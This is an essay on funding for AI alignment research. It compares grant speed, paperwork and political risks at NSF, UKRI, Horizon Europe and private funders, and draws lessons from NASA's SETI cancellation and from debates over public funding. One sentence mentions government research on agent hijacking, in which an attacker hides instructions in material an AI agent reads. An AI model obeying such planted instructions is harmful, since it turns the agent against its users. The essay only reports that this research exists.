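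In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks also exaggerate what AI does in real research. Naam compared projected horizons with data on actual use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizon was 33 times as long as the actual one at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. The horizon at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than projected. However, Naam estimated the projected horizons from scores on a different index, so the conversion could explain some of the gap. If Naam is right, studies of how people work with AI in real laboratories will go out of date more slowly than the table suggests.

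### Which plans age fastest

Research that measures the newest models is the most vulnerable to delays and outdated plans. A group might win a two-year grant to write test tasks at the limit of what current agents can do. It starts with two-hour tasks and budgets for 100 attempts by paid experts, to measure how long each task takes a person. After that limit has doubled six times, a task at the limit would take an expert 128 hours, and the same budget would cover one or two attempts.

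Theory should go out of date more slowly. A theorem about how an idealised reasoner should handle unproved mathematical statements stays true when new models are released. Methods can last too. NSF grantees were still extending Simplex, a control design from the 1990s, in 2023. Someone working on such problems may gain more from a five-year grant than from a quick funding decision, since a short grant would force them to start looking for the next one before they had made any progress.

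Delay and peer review threaten different parts of the field. Agent foundations research is most at risk from peer review, while a seven-month wait would do it relatively little harm. Experiments on current models have a good chance of being approved by reviewers, but the results may be largely out of date by the time they come out.

### Time spent on paperwork

The best evidence on how much time grant applications take comes from Australia. Danielle Herbert and colleagues (2013), in *On the time spent preparing grant proposals*, surveyed 285 medical researchers who had submitted 632 proposals to the national health research council. Each proposal took an average of 34 working days of researchers' time, and 21% of the proposals won funding, so researchers spent about 160 working days per grant won. Those who spent longer on a proposal were no more likely to succeed.

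An American survey found that applications took less time. In *To Apply or Not to Apply*, Ted and Courtney von Hippel (2015) asked 113 astronomers and 82 psychologists about their federal grant applications. The average proposal took the lead researcher 116 hours and the co-investigators another 55, about four working weeks in all. Again, applicants who spent longer were no more successful. Both surveys rely on people's memories of a task that most of them dislike, so the true figures may be somewhat lower.

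Winning a grant brings more paperwork. In 2018 the Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of US universities and federal agencies, surveyed 11,167 lead researchers on federal projects. The researchers estimated that administrative requirements, including writing proposals and reports, took up 44% of their research time on those projects.

Horizon Europe applicants face worse odds than the Australians did. The European Commission's *Annual Report on Research and Technological Development Activities of the European Union* (2026) gives a success rate of 14% for 2021–2025. Officials turned down about 70% of the proposals that had scored high enough for funding, because the money had run out. Many grants also require partners. According to EU Monitor, 55% of the grants awarded by the end of 2024 had several recipients, with 11.5 participants on average. A four-person alignment group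 would have to find and coordinate these partners before it knew whether it would get any money.

The Commission has tried to reduce the work of applying. For 29 topics, applicants now submit a short proposal first and write the full version only if that passes. This should help unsuccessful applicants most, though those who win funding have to go through two rounds.

### Fast grants

Funding can be much quicker. In April 2020 the entrepreneur Patrick Collison, the economist Tyler Cowen and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu started Fast Grants, a private scheme for research on COVID-19. Scientists could complete the form in under half an hour, and the first applicants had a decision within 48 hours. When the founders later surveyed the scientists they had funded, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months (*What We Learned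 Doing Fast Grants*, 2021).

These answers come from grateful recipients, with no comparison group of rejected applicants. Most recipients already had laboratories and staff, so they could skip the hiring stage. An alignment researcher setting up a new group would gain less from a 48-hour decision.

Public funders can speed up too. NSF's RAPID grants let officials approve up to $200,000 for urgent one-year projects without outside review, though they are mainly for events such as earthquakes and epidemics. UKRI cut the time from deadline to decision by 53–65% when it tried distributed review (Times Higher Education, *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*, 2026). If the same saving applied to its ordinary grants, the median wait would fall from 194.5 days to between 68 and 91, which would roughly meet UKRI's 2031 goal for grants on topics that applicants choose.

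Other ways of saving time could hurt unconventional work. The measures UKRI has been introducing since October 2026 include trials in which its own staff reject some applications before any expert reads them. UKRI is also working with universities to limit applications to some popular schemes. If a university can submit only a few proposals, it will probably pick the ones it expects to win. UKRI does plan to let reviewers give extra weight to novelty, which might partly make up for this.

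UKRI has good reason to hurry, because it gets 16,000 applications a year and there are worries that generative AI is increasing the number. If AI makes proposals much easier to write, a funder that keeps its old procedures will get slower.

### Rules that are hardest on small groups

Payment rules that a university can cope with could close a small nonprofit. Innovate UK, the part of UKRI that funds companies, normally pays quarterly in arrears. A six-person group that spends £60,000 a month and receives its first payment a month after the quarter ends would have to find £240,000 before any public money arrives. Horizon Europe pays part of the grant in advance, so groups need less money up front.

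Overheads, the shared costs of running an organisation, are a less obvious problem. UKRI normally pays 80% of a research project's full cost, so a £500,000 project leaves the host institution £100,000 short. A university can cover the gap from its other income, but a small institute would probably have to ask a donor. US agencies let an organisation without a negotiated overhead rate add 15% to most direct costs, while large universities often negotiate rates above 50%. A small group has lower overheads, but it still needs an accountant and someone who understands federal rules.

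Eligibility rules vary by funder. NSF accepts proposals from research nonprofits as well as universities, while UKRI's research councils fund universities and institutes they have approved in advance. Independent groups can become eligible by joining a university's bid, as they must for AI Forge's one-year projects, but the university then holds the contract and takes a share of the funding for overheads.

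Fixed milestones are especially awkward in a fast-moving field. The EU now pays many grants as lump sums, with a set amount for each completed block of work. Researchers no longer have to account for every expense, and the European Office of Cyprus' *For every euro invested Horizon Europe generates up to €11* estimates that this cuts administrative costs by 14–30%. But a team that wants to drop a block of work because a new model has made it pointless must renegotiate the grant or risk losing the payment.

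Computing budgets have a similar weakness, because a group has to guess years ahead which models it will test and what they will cost. NSF lets universities move money between most budget lines without asking permission. That helps if computing costs more than planned and something else costs less, but it does not increase the total.

### Private funders can also be slow

A two-month private grant is a best case, not a typical one. Coefficient Giving's 12-day approval was for a famous mathematician's institute. Unlike NSF, private funders of AI safety rarely publish decision times, so nobody can say how long a less prominent applicant usually waits. The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes most of its grants in scheduled rounds, so applicants may have to wait for one to open. Macroscopic doesn't reply to most applicants, which is arguably worse than a slow rejection because they can't tell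 when to give up and try elsewhere.

Speed also doesn't guarantee that the money will last. The FTX Future Fund operated only from the end of February 2022 to mid-November. A team that met a Horizon Europe application deadline on the day the fund launched could have waited the full eight months for its contract, signed it in late October, and still had its grant after the fund collapsed.

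## Political direction and cancelled programmes

The comparison with the FTX fund assumes that a government will keep paying the grants it has signed, but in 2025 NSF ended more than 1,600 of its grants early. Politicians can also redirect research in milder ways. They can rename a programme or its subject, which may change very little, or they can change who approves awards, which affects every later applicant.

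### New names for the safety institutes

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government announced that the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary at the time, said its work would not change.

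If anything, things got better for alignment researchers. AISI launched the Alignment Project less than six months later. Its second round has yet to appear, though that may not have a political cause. Researchers who study discrimination by AI systems had more reason to complain, since the government had told them that the institute would no longer cover the subject.

The American institute changed more. It had grown out of President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked on taking office. A new order (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one. In March 2025 Will Knight of *Wired* reported that the institute had sent its research partners a revised agreement. The institute had removed AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills it sought, dropped work on labelling AI-generated content, and asked partners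 to prioritise "reducing ideological bias".

These instructions went to a consortium of companies, universities and nonprofits that work with the institute under cooperative research agreements. American law lets a federal laboratory contribute staff and equipment to such an agreement but not money, so the new wording redirected unpaid collaboration without cutting anyone's grant. It may still have influenced what the partners chose to work on, because they want to stay on good terms with an agency that writes standards. The demand resembles alignment work, because a developer who wants a model to stop favouring one political side has to identify the model's learned preferences and change them without causing new problems.

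In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that censorship and regulation had been imposed "under the guise of national security". National security is nevertheless the new centre's main job, and much of its testing continued. In January 2025 its staff had published work on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. In September they tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for the same weakness.

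### "Super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to replace the terms "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". AI safety researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything, but the order applies the new term to whatever US law already defines as artificial intelligence. NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) quotes that definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, including a program that recommends films.

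Because the order exempts existing rules, contracts and grants (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*), no funded project had to change. NSF now says it has invested in super intelligence since the early 1960s, but its "Find funding in SI" button still searches for "artificial intelligence", and the National AI Research Institutes have kept their name. The Energy Department announced awards to advance super intelligence for science, and half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their titles (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

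The confusion creates a small problem for alignment research. Someone who wanted to know how much NSF spends on the risks of superintelligent systems could once start by searching for "superintelligence". In new documents, that search will turn up crop monitoring and hospital scheduling. Applicants who use the word in its older sense will also have to say so.

The label could start to affect funding if the definition changes. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress and advise on whether it should replace the legal one. A narrow definition might help alignment researchers by giving officials a category for very capable systems. Although the order binds agencies and not applicants, cautious applicants may also use the new term because Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy".

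### What the AI Action Plan did for interpretability

The administration that removed "AI safety" from its partners' agreement also gave some alignment research its strongest official backing so far. Its AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, contains nearly a hundred federal actions, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025). The plan's section on interpretability, control and robustness says that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that this makes the systems hard to use in defence and other areas where lives are at stake.

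Under the plan, DARPA would lead a programme in the three areas, with NSF and the renamed institute as partners. Officials were also to prioritise these areas in the next national strategy for AI research and organise events where academics would test AI systems for transparency and security flaws. The plan set no budget for these measures, but AI Forge followed within a year.

The plan also directed the government's standards agency to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidelines on AI risk. With research on what happens inside neural networks given higher priority and research on how AI spreads false claims dropped from the priorities, a researcher's prospects depended heavily on the topic. Andrew Feig of the Research Corporation for Science Advancement, a foundation, told Physics Today that scientists outside the administration's favoured fields, which he said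 included AI, "had better be ready to pivot".

Political interest can help safety research as well as threaten it. An alignment researcher could reasonably prefer a government that dislikes the word "safety" but funds interpretability to one that praises safety but funds very little. But support based on one administration's priorities may end when another takes over.

### Who approves a grant

*Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025), an order of 7 August published in the Federal Register, gave political appointees a formal say over individual grants. A senior political appointee at each agency, or someone the appointee designates, must approve every new call for proposals and check awards before they go out. Awards must, where applicable, "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". Appointees may take advice from peer reviewers but may not "routinely defer" to them,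 and they must review awards again every year.

NSF's reviewers have only ever given advice. Career officials, who usually have scientific training and know the field, made the decisions. A political appointee can now overrule both, and may have hundreds of proposals from unrelated fields to review.

The administration's complaints about the old system are not all partisan. The order mentions published results that other scientists cannot reproduce, money lost to university overheads, and applicants who win because they can afford legal and technical help. Its remedies include several that small alignment groups might have asked for themselves:

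- plain-language calls that people can answer without expert help
- a preference, other things being equal, for institutions with low overheads
- awards spread more widely, so that the same few groups do not keep winning
- some money for research with long-term, breakthrough potential

Another clause, which says awards should include "clear benchmarks for measuring success", would hurt immature lines of research. The yearly review also checks for substantial progress. Researchers in agent foundations have no such benchmarks, and would have to explain this to an appointee every year.

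An appointee could also rescue an unusual proposal that reviewers had marked down. Interpretability and control are among the president's stated priorities, so proposals in those areas may do well at this stage. But a four-year project approved in 2026 will run into the next presidency, whose appointees may have been told that AI takeover is a fantasy, or that it is the only AI risk worth studying.

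Elected governments are entitled to set priorities for public research, and earlier ones also attached political aims to grants. President George W. Bush restricted federal money for embryonic stem cell research in 2001, for moral reasons that many voters shared. In 2013 Congress barred NSF from funding political science unless it served national security or the economy, and NSF cancelled a round of applications. Under President Biden, the Energy Department's Office of Science required applicants to submit a plan for promoting inclusion, which reviewers assessed. The 2025 order goes further by extending political review to individual awards in every field.

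In May 2026, the White House budget office and 41 agencies and departments proposed a rule that would turn much of the order into binding regulation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026), an agency can currently end a grant that no longer serves the programme's goals or the agency's priorities. Under the new rule, it could end a grant whenever it decided that doing so was in its own interest. Hospital representatives cited by Singh (2026) in *US schools, research advocates urge withdrawal of proposed rule on federal grants* say the proposal would also abolish existing appeals. The University of Michigan adds that it would eliminate fixed-amount awards and subawards, which give a recipient an agreed sum without requiring it to account for every cost. Losing these would hurt small nonprofits hoping to join a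 university's project.

The proposal drew almost half a million public responses (Roll Call, *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules*, 2026). Some objections came from the president's own party. Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate's spending committee, wrote to the budget office with concerns (AERA, *House and Senate Advance Continuing Resolutions to Extend Current Funding Through December*). Congress then blocked the rule until 11 December 2026, as Zhang had expected in *Congress Delays OMB Grantmaking Rule with Stopgap Funding Bill* (2026). The Senate voted 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48 (Nonprofit Brief, *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law*, 2026).

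The block does not affect the 2025 order itself, and agencies can still end grants under existing contract terms. *Protecting Research in the Final Stretch of 2026* (Ngun, 2026) reports that some agencies have started adopting parts of the unfinished rule on their own. Ngun works for a group that campaigns against the rule, but credits NSF with scaling back some of its changes after public comments and pressure from Congress.

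### The grants NSF ended in 2025

NSF began cancelling grants in bulk on 18 April 2025, the same day it published new priorities. Under these, it would no longer support research aimed at combating misinformation if the results could be used to restrict Americans' lawful speech, and efforts to bring more people into science had to be open to everyone. By early summer it had ended more than 1,600 grants, originally worth over $1 billion in total. NSF makes roughly 11,000 awards a year, many for three years or more, so it cancelled at most about 5% of the grants then running.

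Science education lost the most money, mainly because NSF's education programmes had funded many projects to recruit women and ethnic minorities. Studies of misinformation were another clear target. The August order later accused NSF of having spent millions on "AI-powered social media censorship tools", repeating a 2024 accusation by Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee. The researchers generally described their projects as tools to help readers, journalists or platforms assess content.

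Some alignment research lies close to that line. A project on whether chatbots mislead their users could be described as research on deception by AI systems or on misinformation. After April 2025, any sensible applicant would choose the first description. Ordinary technical terms could also draw scrutiny. The *Washington Post* reported in February 2025 that NSF staff were checking grants for a list of terms that included "biases" and "institutional". In machine learning, "bias" commonly means a systematic error.

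Scientists, universities and states sued, with mixed results.

| Who sued | Court and date, 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| University of California researchers | San Francisco, 23 June and 12 August | Judge ordered NSF to restore terminated grants, then suspended ones at UCLA |
| Sixteen states | New York, 1 August | Judge declined to restore grants while the case continued |
| Public health researchers and states, against NIH | Supreme Court, 21 August | Five of nine justices held that such claims probably belong in a court that handles government contracts |
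| Harvard | Boston, 3 September | Judge ruled the terminations unlawful; the government appealed |
| Physics teachers and other groups | Washington, 10 September | Judge declined to restore grants while the case continued |

The Supreme Court's decision matters most for future grantees because the contracts court can award money but normally can't order an agency to restart a project. If a researcher wins there after two years, their group may no longer exist by the time they get compensation.

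No alignment grant is known to have been ended because of its subject. This is only weak evidence that such grants are safe from political cancellation, because NSF has so few of them. If 20 had been running and NSF had cancelled 5% of all its grants at random, it would have ended one of the 20 on average. NSF publishes its list of terminated awards, so someone could check it for alignment projects.

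NSF very likely stopped two AI safety projects for a time in 2025, for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. Of the 11 first-round awards in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, these were the only two about AI that generates text or other sequences, and they were led from Harvard and UCLA. In May NSF terminated its grants to Harvard as part of the administration's conflict with the university over antisemitism and how it was run. In late July it suspended about 300 grants at UCLA in a similar dispute. Both safety projects were still within their normal terms when this happened.

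A government that wants to punish a university can stop all of its public grants, because the university is their legal recipient. An alignment researcher there can't reduce this risk by choosing a safer topic or more careful words. An independent nonprofit avoids this risk, but it has fewer lawyers if the government targets it directly.

The programme's private partners could have done little to protect these projects, because NSF managed the awards. A partner would have had to make a new grant to keep a cancelled project going.

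Foundations stepped in for some scientists. According to Physics Today, the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation set aside $55 million for about 400 postdoctoral researchers, and the Simons Foundation put up $45 million to help institutions in New York State hire 55 junior academics. The Research Corporation divided $800,000 among 11 scientists whose federal money had stopped or was late. Harvey Fineberg, a former president of the Moore Foundation, said philanthropies can cover small shortfalls but not large ones.

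Private funding for alignment is unusually large compared with the gap that cancelled public grants would leave. Coefficient Giving could replace a cancelled $1 million NSF grant with about a day's spending at its 2026 rate. That would stop being true after a handover, once private donors had moved on and a whole research line depended on the agency. If 5% of grants were cancelled each year, a four-year grant would have almost a one in five chance of ending early. NSF rarely ended grants for political reasons before 2025, so 5% may be far too high for a normal year, but applicants can't know which years will be normal.

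### NASA's search for extraterrestrial intelligence

Congress can also end a whole programme. NASA had paid for small studies of how to detect radio signals from other civilisations since the early 1970s. In 1978 Senator William Proxmire gave the work a Golden Fleece, a mock award for wasting public money, and he later got Congress to remove its funding for 1982. The astronomer Carl Sagan persuaded Proxmire to stop opposing the work, and Congress restored the funding the next year.

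After a decade of building equipment, NASA started observing on 12 October 1992. It planned to spend about $100 million over ten years on two searches. A team from NASA's Ames Research Center would point large radio telescopes at up to 1,000 nearby Sun-like stars and listen for faint signals, while the Jet Propulsion Laboratory would use NASA's own antennas to sweep the whole sky for stronger ones. Astronomers had endorsed the search in successive ten-yearly reviews of their field's priorities. NASA had also given it a plainer name, the High Resolution Microwave Survey.

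Congress cancelled NASA's search for extraterrestrial intelligence despite its endorsements and its new name. On 22 September 1993 the Senate voted 77 to 23 for an amendment by Richard Bryan, a Democrat from Nevada, to end its funding. Bryan hoped it would be "the end of Martian hunting season at the taxpayer's expense". The House agreed in October. NASA had asked for about $12 million for the coming year and got $1 million to close the programme down. The agency had spent roughly $60 million on the subject over two decades.

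In *Searching for Good Science* (1999), the NASA historian Stephen Garber attributes the cancellation mostly to politics. Congress was under pressure to reduce the deficit, and NASA had just lost a spacecraft on its way to Mars. The programme was easy to joke about and had few contractors to lobby for it. Cancelling it saved less than 0.1% of NASA's budget, which did very little for the deficit, though Bryan's supporters could fairly reply that a search with no guaranteed result was reasonable to give up in a tight year.

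The search of nearby stars survived. The SETI Institute, a California nonprofit founded in 1984, already employed many of the people who worked on it. NASA lent the institute the equipment, and technology founders including William Hewlett, David Packard, Gordon Moore and Paul Allen gave several million dollars. Observations resumed under the name Project Phoenix in February 1995, 16 months after the cancellation, at a telescope in Australia. By 2004 the team had examined about 800 stars, close to the number NASA had originally planned, and had found no signals.

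The sweep of the whole sky ended for good because it relied on NASA's antennas and on staff at a NASA laboratory, which no private group could take over. The subject also became risky for NASA officials, who for about 25 years funded almost no searches for signals. In 2018, after members of Congress had shown interest, the agency held a workshop to reconsider.

Private funding was also unsteady. Allen paid for much of a new radio telescope array in California, which opened in 2007 with 42 of its 350 planned dishes. The University of California, Berkeley ran it, partly with state and NSF money. When that money ran short in 2011, the array shut down for months until the SETI Institute found other support. Large, long-term funding came only in 2015, when the investor Yuri Milner promised $100 million over ten years.

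Agent foundations resembles NASA's search for extraterrestrial intelligence in ways that should worry anyone planning to move it to public funding. It is cheap, no industry supports it, and a hostile politician could make an award title about idealised reasoners sound ridiculous. Interpretability is better protected because the armed forces and the largest AI companies all want it. If either programme is cancelled, its survival will depend on whether an independent group still employs the researchers and can run the work without government equipment. Theorists need very little equipment, but a group that runs its experiments on a government supercomputer might be unable to continue, like the search team that needed NASA's antennas.

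## How unconventional research lines can be lost

NASA's searches for extraterrestrial signals stopped because they lost their funding. But a line of research can also be lost while its field is well funded, if a flood of less relevant work makes it too hard for newcomers and funders to find. Some alignment researchers fear this more than cancellation.

### Wentworth's argument

In July 2023 the alignment theorist John Wentworth reported in a LessWrong post, *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, that private funders had more good applicants than money. When a commenter asked why so few people were lobbying for public funding, Wentworth replied that no funding would be better than public funding.

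The argument starts with the politician at the top of a public programme, who will either spread the money for political reasons or defer to the field's recognised experts. A large sum then attracts people whose projects are about alignment in name only, and Wentworth expected them to make up more than 90% of the field. Ideas spread in a field when its median researcher finds them convincing. The best researchers may recognise bad work, but the majority decide what gets cited, and later what gets funded. Alignment has no equivalent of the clinical trial, which gives medicine some protection because a drug eventually has to work in one.

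Another commenter asked Wentworth to name one kind of research that public funding would have prevented. Wentworth thought this was the wrong question and answered with a folk tale. A farmer catches a leprechaun and makes him point out the tree where his gold is buried. The farmer ties a ribbon around the tree and goes home for a shovel, but when he comes back, every tree in the forest has a ribbon. Wentworth's point was that good research would still happen, but competent researchers couldn't find each other, students would learn from the wrong people, and officials wouldn't know which expert to ask.

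Unconventional research lines could be lost even while the amount of good work grows. Suppose, for illustration, that a field has 100 researchers and half of them work on the real problem. A government programme then brings in 900 more, 5% of whom work on it. The number working on the real problem nearly doubles, from 50 to 95, but their share falls from 50% to 9.5%. If a funder picks three reviewers at random, the chance that at least two of them work on the real problem drops from one in two to about one in 40.

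Funders don't pick reviewers at random. If officials and students can identify the 95, the programme has done a lot of good. So the argument depends more on whether people outside the field can tell weak work from the rest than on how much weak work there is.

Wentworth was fairly sure that a large injection of public money would do at most a tenth of the good its size suggests, but unsure whether dilution alone would make it harmful. He expected harm mainly because the money would also speed up work on making AI more capable. He gave little support for that in the thread, and the effect would depend heavily on what the money funded.

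### Psychology, cancer and large fields

Wentworth's main example of a field led astray by its median researcher was psychology before its replication crisis, in which other teams repeated well-known experiments and often failed to get the same results. The history partly supports him. In 1962 the psychologist Jacob Cohen showed that typical studies had only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. He explained the problem clearly, but most of the field carried on as before, and when Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer checked again in 1989, the odds had not improved.

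Psychologists may not have kept running small studies out of ignorance. Such studies were cheap and journals readily published them, so even a psychologist who understood Cohen had reasons to run one. In that case, the problem would be incentives, which a funder can change, for example by paying for larger studies.

Wentworth was also unfair to Carol Dweck, who studies whether students do better when they believe that ability can grow. In 2019 Dweck, David Yeager and colleagues published an experiment with about 12,000 American ninth-graders, having planned the analysis in advance. A short online lesson raised the grades of lower-achieving students by a tenth of a grade point, which is much less than enthusiasts had promised but still an improvement.

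The cancer comparison is weaker. Wentworth pointed to a chart showing that cancer drugs fail in trials more often than other drugs, and suggested that cutting cancer funding tenfold might only bring the success rate back to normal, with about the same benefits. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, did find that 5.3% of cancer drugs entering human trials between 2011 and 2020 eventually won approval, against 7.9% of all drugs. But companies pay for most drug trials, so this gap is weak evidence of how well governments choose research. Companies can also charge a lot for a cancer drug that works, which gives them reason to test drugs that are less likely to succeed, and cancer may simply be harder to treat than most diseases.

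There is better evidence on what extra public money achieves. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat measured this using quirks in NIH's funding rules that gave some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. An extra $10 million led to about 2.7 more patents by companies. More patents don't necessarily mean more cures, and the study covers modest changes in funding rather than a tenfold cut. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that nine-tenths of the money achieves nothing.

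The best support for Wentworth comes from a study that neither side mentioned, Johan Chu and James Evans's *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), which examined how citations change as fields grow. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received roughly 9% of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received about 17%. In large fields, the same famous papers remained the most cited, and new ones rarely joined them. Chu and Evans suggest that overwhelmed readers fall back on work that everyone already knows, which is close to Wentworth's forest of ribbons.

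Their result is about the size of a field, though, so it would apply equally if private donors had paid for the growth. One of Wentworth's critics made this point in the thread and added that alignment had fewer researchers than linguistics. Alignment has grown a lot since then, mostly with private money.

### The replies about France and private funders

In the most interesting reply, a commenter argued that a field's success depends mainly on the nature of its problems, the people who join early and the number of secure jobs, and cited France as evidence. The French state employs many mathematicians in permanent posts, and France has won 13 Fields Medals, the best-known prize in mathematics, against 15 for the United States, which has about five times as many people.

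The total depends on who counts as French. It includes Alexander Grothendieck, who was stateless at the time and did much of his best-known work at an institute that private companies helped start. Most of the others studied at one highly selective school, the École normale supérieure, so how France trains mathematicians may matter as much as how it employs them. Even so, public money pays for most French mathematics and has plainly not ruined it.

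However, a permanent post differs from an NSF grant. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) distinguishes systems in which scientists compete for money, usually by writing proposals, from those in which they receive it without competing, as when a government funds a university directly. The French posts are closer to the second kind. Once hired, a mathematician can spend ten years on a strange idea without asking a panel for permission. The example therefore supports creating public jobs in agent foundations but does little to support public project grants. Even for those jobs, the hiring committee might be as sceptical as any review panel.

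Another commenter objected that mathematics is almost the opposite of alignment, because a reader can check that a proof is right. The theorems in an alignment paper may be correct but have nothing to do with real AI systems. This objection is fair, and it applies most strongly to the alignment work that looks most like mathematics.

Wentworth's critics had a stronger case about private funders. Wentworth thought these funders understood the problem well enough to pick out useful work. The commenter who brought up France had talked to some of them and reported that they mostly relied on superficial markers and rarely looked closely at technical details. Figures from elsewhere in Wentworth's thread make this plausible. Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants in 2022, worth over $70 million in total, and its staff told people at a conference the next year that they had too few qualified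 grantmakers to hand out the money faster.

Some alignment theorists now complain that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives too little to work that isn't empirical. Its $160 million grant to Resolution is a strong counterexample, but one grant to a team with an established reputation doesn't show that the foundation could recognise an unknown theorist. A private funder's advantage may come less from insight than from the freedom to back someone without convincing a committee.

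### Whether better feedback solves the problem

Another reply was that dilution should be less of a problem for interpretability and other experimental work, where researchers find out fairly quickly whether a method works. Machine learning grew enormously, with a good deal of public money, and kept making progress. Its main conferences reject about three-quarters of the papers they receive.

Wentworth accepted that interpretability is useful but thought the reply missed the danger. If everyone moves to problems with good feedback, nobody will work on the failures that give no warning, which he expects to include the worst ones. The disagreement is about AI as well as funding. Someone who expects dangerous behaviour to appear first in weaker models, where researchers can study it, has much less reason to worry about a field that lets experimental results guide its work.

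DARPA had lost confidence in speech recognition research, but began funding it again in the mid-1980s. The programme manager, Charles Wayne, required teams to test their systems on the same recordings and had a neutral government agency score the results. Many engineers disliked this at first, but it made weak work easy to spot, and error rates fell steadily for years. However, the winning systems used statistics learned from recordings, and methods based on rules written by linguists largely disappeared.

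Neural networks nearly disappeared too. For most of two decades they offered too little improvement on the standard systems to win over the field, and then around 2012 they overtook those systems. A funder that followed scores alone would have had little reason to keep supporting them in the meantime. But in 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research started a small programme, led by Geoffrey Hinton, that brought together neural network researchers when few others in AI took the approach seriously. The institute gets much of its money from Canadian governments, so public money helped keep an unconventional line alive, through an organisation willing to base its funding on its judgement of the researchers rather than on scores.

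### Habryka's objections to NSF money

Oliver Habryka argued against public funding more than a year before Wentworth did. In early 2022, *Action*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked readers to help persuade NSF to choose AI safety as a topic for its Convergence Accelerator, a programme then worth about $12.5 million. The computer scientist Shiri Dori-Hacohen had proposed the campaign. She said a coordinated group of researchers had previously got the programme to adopt disinformation as a topic, which led to $9 million in funding, some of it for her own work.

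The campaign did not succeed, and NSF chose water, chemical sensing and bio-inspired design as its topics for 2023. The precedent also looks worse now, because the disinformation topic became the main target when House Republicans accused NSF in 2024 of paying for censorship.

Habryka thought NSF's involvement in AI safety would probably be bad for the world, and gave what he called a very rough outline of his reasons. He believed public funding had derailed nanotechnology. He also thought AI safety already had plenty of money, and saw no substantial chance of that changing within a few years, since funding was growing faster than the supply of good researchers.

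That forecast soon proved wrong. The FTX Future Fund collapsed in November 2022, and by the following July Wentworth reported a shortage. A supporter of the campaign had warned that the surplus could easily reverse, but had in mind a wave of new researchers rather than the loss of a major donor. This is a good argument for having a public source of money before a private one fails, even if the public source is worse.

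Habryka's most serious claim was about people at alignment and effective altruism organisations who had accepted money from NSF and other government funders. He had talked to several over the years and thought every one of them regretted it because the funding had strongly distorted their research. This evidence is second-hand. Habryka did not name the people, say how many there were or describe what had changed in their work, and researchers who were happy with their grants may have had less reason to mention them. Someone could easily get better evidence by interviewing the winners of the first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards, now that most of their projects are ending, and asking what they would have studied with unrestricted money.

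Habryka also expected NSF to attract hostile people who would distract the field. He worried too that prestigious research on the dangers of very capable AI might encourage a race to build it, though he admitted to being confused about this. That worry matters less now, because companies and governments are already racing and a few more academic grants would give them little more reason to.

Another participant's prediction in the forum thread held up better. They expected reviewers to have impressive qualifications but little understanding of the problem, applications to take over six months, and good alignment researchers to prefer private money. NSF's grants would therefore go to academics in neighbouring fields who could describe their existing research as safety research. The next year, most of the first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards did go to researchers from neighbouring fields.

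The post's author suggested asking NSF to fund only mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a neural network performs. Many alignment researchers already agreed that this work was useful, and a concrete experimental topic would be harder to stretch to cover other work. But a narrow topic protects a research line only if its researchers have a say in how the topic is defined, as DARPA's loose definition of interpretability in AI Forge shows.

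### When private donors leave

A research line can also be lost if it comes to depend on a single funder. First a government starts paying for the work, then private donors decide their money will do more good elsewhere, students pick topics that the government funds, and finally the government decides to stop funding the work. Economists have studied whether donors leave when public money arrives, and their results are mixed.

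In *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* (2011), James Andreoni and Abigail Payne followed more than 8,000 US charities and found that government grants displaced private donations by about 75%. This happened mostly because the charities cut their fundraising, not because donors decided to give less. A $10,000 grant led a charity to cut its fundraising by $1,370, which reduced donations by $7,271.

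University research seems to work differently. In *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding* (2016), Lauren Lanahan, Alexandra Graddy-Reed and Maryann Feldman found that a 1% rise in federal funding for a university's research in a field came with a 0.41% rise in funding from nonprofits and a 0.47% rise from industry. So public money attracted private money, perhaps because a federal grant signals quality or pays for equipment that other projects can use. But nonprofits gave universities roughly a tenth as much as the federal government did, so an extra federal dollar came with only about four more cents from nonprofits.

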